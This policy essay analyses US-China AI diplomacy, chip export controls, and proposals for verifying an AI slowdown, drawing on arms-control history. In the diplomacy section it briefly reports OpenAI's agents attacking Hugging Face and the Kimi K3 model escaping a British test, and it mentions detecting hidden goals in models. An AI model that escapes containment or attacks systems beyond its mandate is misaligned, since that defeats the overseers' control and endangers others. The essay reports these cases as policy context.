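If this pattern holds, American racing loosens Chinese regulation. It also gives Beijing new reasons to worry about security. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure and called for stronger AI security in all areas. Of all American policies, the export controls on chips have had the clearest effect, which is to push China to make its own.

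There is much less evidence about how China responds to American restraint, because there has been so little restraint to respond to. China's first warning about loss of control came in 2024, two years before American companies asked for a slowdown, so it can't have been a response to that request. Anthropic announced its six-week delay only on 30 November. The claim in the race argument that China would ignore American restraint is therefore mostly untested, and so is the hope that China would copy it. Chinese companies have taken precautions that require little sacrifice without waiting for American restraint, but nobody in the Chinese government has publicly offered one that would require a large sacrifice.

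### How far to trust the evidence

Official warnings about AI may serve other purposes. Qing Yuan says no country can manage the dangers alone, then praises the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has set up in Shanghai and attacks export controls. A shared risk helps justify both positions. But the warning appeared in *Qiushi*, which publishes in Chinese for party officials. If Beijing had only wanted to impress foreigners, it would have done better to publish the warning in *China Daily*, which is aimed at them.

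Enforcement is harder to judge. The censorship rules have visibly delayed some models, but there seems to be no public case of a Chinese regulator delaying a model because it might escape human control. Regulators could be doing this privately, but without a published case it is safer to assume that the warnings haven't yet slowed Chinese developers much.

Military work is the largest unknown. Chinese officers have thought about advanced AI, and in January 2025 the army's newspaper published an article on how AGI would change war, translated as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). In September 2026 a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments to be cautious with military AI and avoid an arms race. Neither text reveals what the army is building, and American military programs are secret too. A government that agreed to a slowdown based on such statements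 would take a large risk, so any inspections would have to include military data centers.

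## The diplomatic record: whether rivals can cooperate while they compete

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI several times since 2024 while their governments fought over chips. They have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents and, by American accounts, to keep people in charge of major military decisions. They haven't agreed to slow anything down or to let anyone inspect a data center.

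### From Geneva to Beijing

Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official talks on AI to a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides announced no agreement. More than two years then passed without another official dialogue on AI (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

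Biden and Xi did agree on one thing in that time, affirming in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China had previously resisted saying so in public, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Both governments included the promise in their written accounts of the meeting. They probably gave up little by making it, since neither wanted a computer to start a nuclear war. The agreement included no way to check whether either side was keeping it.

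Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers beef, soybeans and 200 Boeing aircraft but doesn't mention AI. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised something narrower, a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Four months later, nobody had signed anything (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

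### The two September texts

The weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during their trade talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the first AI dialogue, but it was the first since the one in Geneva. After the summit, each government published its own account of what the leaders agreed. The table compares the wording quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) with that in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026).

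| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

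The American and Chinese accounts describe essentially the same agreement. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI. Since the American term covers AI in general, the difference probably doesn't change what the two sides can discuss in the dialogue. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, after drug enforcement and before two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta.

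Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it isn't clear what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

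In talks before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Of the summer's accidents, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not have qualified, and Kimi K3's escape from a British test almost certainly wouldn't have, yet both were warnings that a rival developer could use. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet about accidents. In 1986 Soviet officials said nothing in public about the explosion at Chernobyl until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation.

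### Trump's refusals

The day after the White House published its text, Trump told reporters he didn't want to combine American and Chinese efforts on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The following Tuesday he said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal together with the White House's voluntary accord with six companies.

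Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said America was committed to dialogue but wouldn't let it "drift toward global governance". China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

Trump was probably rejecting joint rules and shared technology rather than the incident channel he had just approved. His reason fits that reading, because the leading country gives up some of its lead when it shares technology but gives away much less when it warns about an escaped model. The talks also continued. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a 10 November speech in which Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

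### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish such guardrails. The site aggregates financial news, and the phrase "minimum guardrails" doesn't seem to come from any published official text. Nobody has explained what the guardrails would be. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, so he probably didn't have binding rules in mind.

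The other result concerns military AI. The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise: that humans are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI may not be "autonomous for major military actions".

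The broad version would ban weapons that navies already use, since some warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor to approve each shot. The narrow version would let a general approve an operation and leave almost everything after that to AI. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers much more than the nuclear promise made in Lima, but the Lima promise is in writing, while the new one seems to rest on Bessent's account.

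There is no clear public evidence that the dialogue promised for November met as a separate session. Bessent had expected the leaders' meeting to advance it, and Trump said he and Xi discussed superintelligence, so their conversation may have been the only dialogue that took place. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Talks and chip policy side by side

| Date | AI diplomacy | American chip policy |
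|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva end without a result | The controls of 2022 and 2023 are in force |
| November 2024 | Promise on nuclear weapons in Lima | Two weeks later Biden restricts sales of advanced memory chips |
| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to hold a dialogue | Looser, with licences for the H200 |
| September 2026 | Agreement in Washington on an incident channel | The H200 licences remain, but China takes few of the chips |
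| November 2026 | Understanding in Shenzhen on military decisions | Three days earlier, Washington restricts rented compute and shipments to Southeast Asia |

China went ahead with the agreement in Shenzhen even though Washington had just restricted its access to chips. That counts against the view that export controls make cooperation impossible, but it doesn't show that the controls produced the agreement. China was hosting the summit and wanted to keep a trade truce, the summer's accidents had frightened people in both countries, and the promise about military decisions may not require either army to change anything. Washington may even have timed the restrictions to gain leverage in the talks, in which case the talks caused the restrictions. Five meetings are too few to tell which of these explanations is right.

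The record also weakens the claim that chip sales make a deal hopeless by giving away America's leverage. Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025 without asking for anything on AI safety. China still agreed to a dialogue five months later and to an incident channel four months after that. Neither agreement required China to give up much, though, so we don't know whether America could have gotten a more demanding one by withholding the chips.

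The H200 probably gave Washington little leverage anyway. After Shenzhen, Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China, which he put down to its efforts to build its own chips. Washington gains little by threatening to withhold a chip that China keeps turning down. China does need better chips, more advanced chipmaking machines and rented computing time, all of which Washington still restricts. Selling Blackwell chips without conditions would therefore give up much more leverage than selling the H200 did.

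China has leverage too. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of the May summit by experts at Stanford and elsewhere, notes that Beijing had suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals only until November 2026. American manufacturers need those minerals, so Washington has to consider what China might withhold before tightening its chip rules. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the dispute over chips and export controls continued after the summit.

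### Pressure or trust

Some people want to keep the controls because they believe China will make a deal only if it is losing. A country that expects to win has little reason to slow down. Amodei's plan, which combines strict controls with an offer to coordinate, is close to this view.

But the same reasoning applies to America. Trump refused to work with China because he thought America was leading by a lot. If only the country that is behind wants a deal, putting China further behind won't get both countries to sign one. Pressure can work only if something else makes the leading country willing, most obviously fear of losing control of AI.

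Others think cooperation is held back more by a lack of trust than by a lack of pressure, and would relax the export controls to build trust. The Cairo Review's essay on the controls roughly makes this argument, blaming them for blocking a safety regime. Chinese officials have complained about American restrictions since Geneva, so the grievance is real. But allowing H200 sales was a modest test of this approach, and it didn't obviously build trust. Beijing held up the imports, and Chinese experts kept describing American safety proposals as containment.

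Trust may matter less than this view assumes. America and the Soviet Union signed their arms control treaties while deeply distrusting each other. They needed a reason to want the agreement and, when cheating was tempting, some way to detect it. Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation on AI safety alongside competition.

### Giving up throttling for pacing

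Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose using chip controls to negotiate an agreement with China. America would threaten to hold back Chinese AI, most obviously by denying it compute, unless China accepted a slowdown that bound both countries and didn't leave China permanently second.

The threat of throttling works only if it comes with an offer of equality, as a simple example shows. Suppose Chinese leaders value finishing first at 1, finishing level with America at 0.5 and staying second forever at 0.2. If a race gives them an even chance of finishing first and otherwise leaves them second, racing is worth 0.6, and they refuse even an equal deal. If throttling cuts their chance to one in four, racing is worth only 0.4, and they accept equality. They would still refuse a deal that kept them second, because racing gives them some chance of finishing first.

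Fear of AI can replace some of the pressure. If the leaders in the unthrottled case also thought a race had a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and valued that outcome at zero, racing would be worth 0.48 to them. They would then accept equality without any threat. These values are invented, but they suggest that evidence about the danger helps in bargaining, and America can share it without giving up any chips.

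One objection to Goldstein and Salib's proposal is that its threat weakens as China makes more of its own chips. Rhodium Group's estimates show how much difference that could make by 2030. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is wrong, America has a strong reason to bargain soon.

China must also believe that the throttling would end if it agreed. Washington doesn't seem to have publicly offered to lift the November restrictions in return for progress on safety, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that they will stay whatever China does. In that case, the restrictions encourage China to build its own chips without giving it a reason to slow down. They could also provoke retaliation, especially over minerals.

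The biggest obstacle may be in Washington. Most American supporters of export controls want them in order to stay ahead, and Goldstein and Salib are asking them to give up that advantage in exchange for an equal agreement. That would make sense to someone who thinks a race is likely to end in disaster, but it would look like surrender to someone who, like Trump, thinks the danger is a hoax.

### Giving up controls for nonproliferation

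Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, has suggested a different exchange, in which America would give up chip controls and China would help build a nonproliferation regime for AI. The regime would aim to keep the most dangerous systems away from criminals, terrorists and perhaps other governments. The protocol Bessent described in May had a similar aim.

Rivals have cooperated before while still competing. In 1968 America and the Soviet Union both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, both could keep building their own.

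Part of an AI version would be unusually easy to check. The main way a dangerous Chinese model could reach criminals is for its developer to publish the weights, and anyone can see whether a company has done so. Withholding weights would be a real sacrifice for China, whose companies win users and influence with open models. A commitment to prevent theft would be much harder to check, because a government might not know that someone had stolen a model.

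The exchange has a serious weakness because China could stop cooperating after a year and keep any chips it had bought. America could reduce this risk by releasing chips in instalments, or by offering rented compute, which a provider can cut off. That possibility might also make rented compute less attractive to China.

Another objection is that nonproliferation wouldn't slow the two leading countries. If America gave up its controls, China would have more compute, America's lead would shrink, and both sides might rush. Gan's model suggests that a verified pause would also be harder to enforce. Mallaby's exchange therefore suits someone who worries mainly about misuse by third parties, but it would give up the best means of buying time to prevent an American or Chinese laboratory from losing control of its AI.

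### What it would take to verify a slowdown

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what a country could gain by breaking it.

| Promise | Reason to break it | How the other country would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Share methods for testing models | Keeping secrets | It receives useful methods or it doesn't |
| Report serious incidents | Avoiding embarrassment | Often only if the harm crosses a border |
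| Keep people in charge of major military actions | Deciding faster in battle | Probably not before a war |
| Stop publishing dangerous models | Winning users and influence | It looks for them online |
| Slow frontier research | Gaining a lead | Inspections, satellites and informants |

A slowdown is the hardest of these promises to enforce, because a country could gain so much by cheating. Inspectors would need to know how many chips each country has. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates for China differ by the equivalent of about 37 data centers the size of Huawei's site in Horinger. Records from the few factories that make advanced processors and memory would narrow that range. China would also have to declare its smuggled chips, which would mean admitting to the smuggling.

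Big data centers are hard to hide. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. But finding a site by satellite is far easier than auditing it that way, as the wide range of Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger shows.

Inspectors would then have to find out whether the chips were training models or serving customers, which a slowdown would probably still allow. Training used to look quite different from ordinary use, but developers now do much of it by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding success, so a large part of training consists of running the model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in which chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model they were training,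 and inspectors would compare the snapshots with what the owner had declared. Another idea is to limit the connections between groups of chips so that they can serve customers but can't easily train a large model together.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a country secretly used 2% of its declared chips for forbidden work, and inspectors could always recognise such work. Then 150 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it, whether the country had one million chips or ten million. Random checks can't find chips that the country never declared, which is why the inventory matters.

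An agreement's design also affects how easy it is to check. If a treaty banned all frontier training, any such training would be a violation. Under Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on compute for capability research, an inspector would have to tell 15% from 25%, and the two sides would have to agree on what counts as capability research, even though much safety research also makes models more useful.

Both governments would worry that inspectors might steal their models. Engineers could address this with sealed equipment that both countries had examined and that reported only whether a computation matched its description. The equipment would need extensive testing before either government relied on it. Military data centers would be the most sensitive sites to inspect, but they would also be the easiest place to cheat if the agreement left them out.

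Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and monitored what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Negotiations had begun six years earlier, in 1981. Six years is a long time in AI, so any government that might want a similar agreement on AI should start building and testing inspection methods before it decides to sign one.

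### American help with nuclear locks

Rivals can sometimes cooperate without inspectors. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks, called permissive action links, to prevent unauthorised use. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to take similar precautions, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American safeguards in a public speech, apparently hoping that Moscow would follow.

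Some accounts also describe Americans explaining the idea to Soviet experts in private. But there is little public evidence of detailed technical help, and it is hard to show that American advice influenced Soviet locks. The case is weaker evidence that sharing worked than that a government can want its rival's weapons to be safer.

The later agreements are much better documented. In 1971 the two governments promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Officials therefore had a clearer rule for when to make contact than the AI channel provides. A hotline had also connected the two capitals for eight years.

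The resemblance to AI is strongest for containment and testing. If a Chinese laboratory let a dangerous system escape, Americans would suffer too, so America gains when Chinese developers learn how to detect hidden goals in a model. China would have its own reasons to use those detection methods, and nobody would need to verify that it did. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices fits this pattern well.

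The comparison with nuclear locks fails where safety research also improves the product. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and much more useful. A description of how to test a model for biological weapons skills might also help someone trying to build a model that has them. Even the locks raised such worries, and the Clinton administration refused when China reportedly asked for American help with them in the 1990s. Governments would have to choose what to share, and could start with incident reports and tests that reveal little about how to build a stronger model.

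### The Soviet Union and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical argument against trusting a rival to keep a treaty it has signed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

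The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work in an organisation called Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

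Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed America was cheating too, but America had ended its offensive programme in 1969. Inspections might therefore have both caught the Soviet Union cheating and removed one of its reasons for doing so, by showing its scientists that the American programme was gone.

AI resembles biology in ways that could make a slowdown hard to verify. The same laboratory can do harmless and forbidden work, the difference may lie in intent, and a government can call a weapons project civilian. Cheating could also do more harm to the side that complies. America had given up biological weapons for its own reasons and still had nuclear ones, so Soviet cheating didn't leave it defenceless. A country that stopped frontier AI research while its rival continued in secret might fall behind in the technology that mattered most.

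A secret frontier AI project is much easier to find than a secret biological weapons programme. A weapons programme can fit into buildings that look like a vaccine factory, while a frontier training run still needs tens of thousands of scarce chips and enough electricity for a town. Informants like Pasechnik could also expose what satellites miss. This advantage may not last, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the number of chips needed fell by two thirds every year, a run that needs 100,000 today would need about 1,200 after four years, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building.
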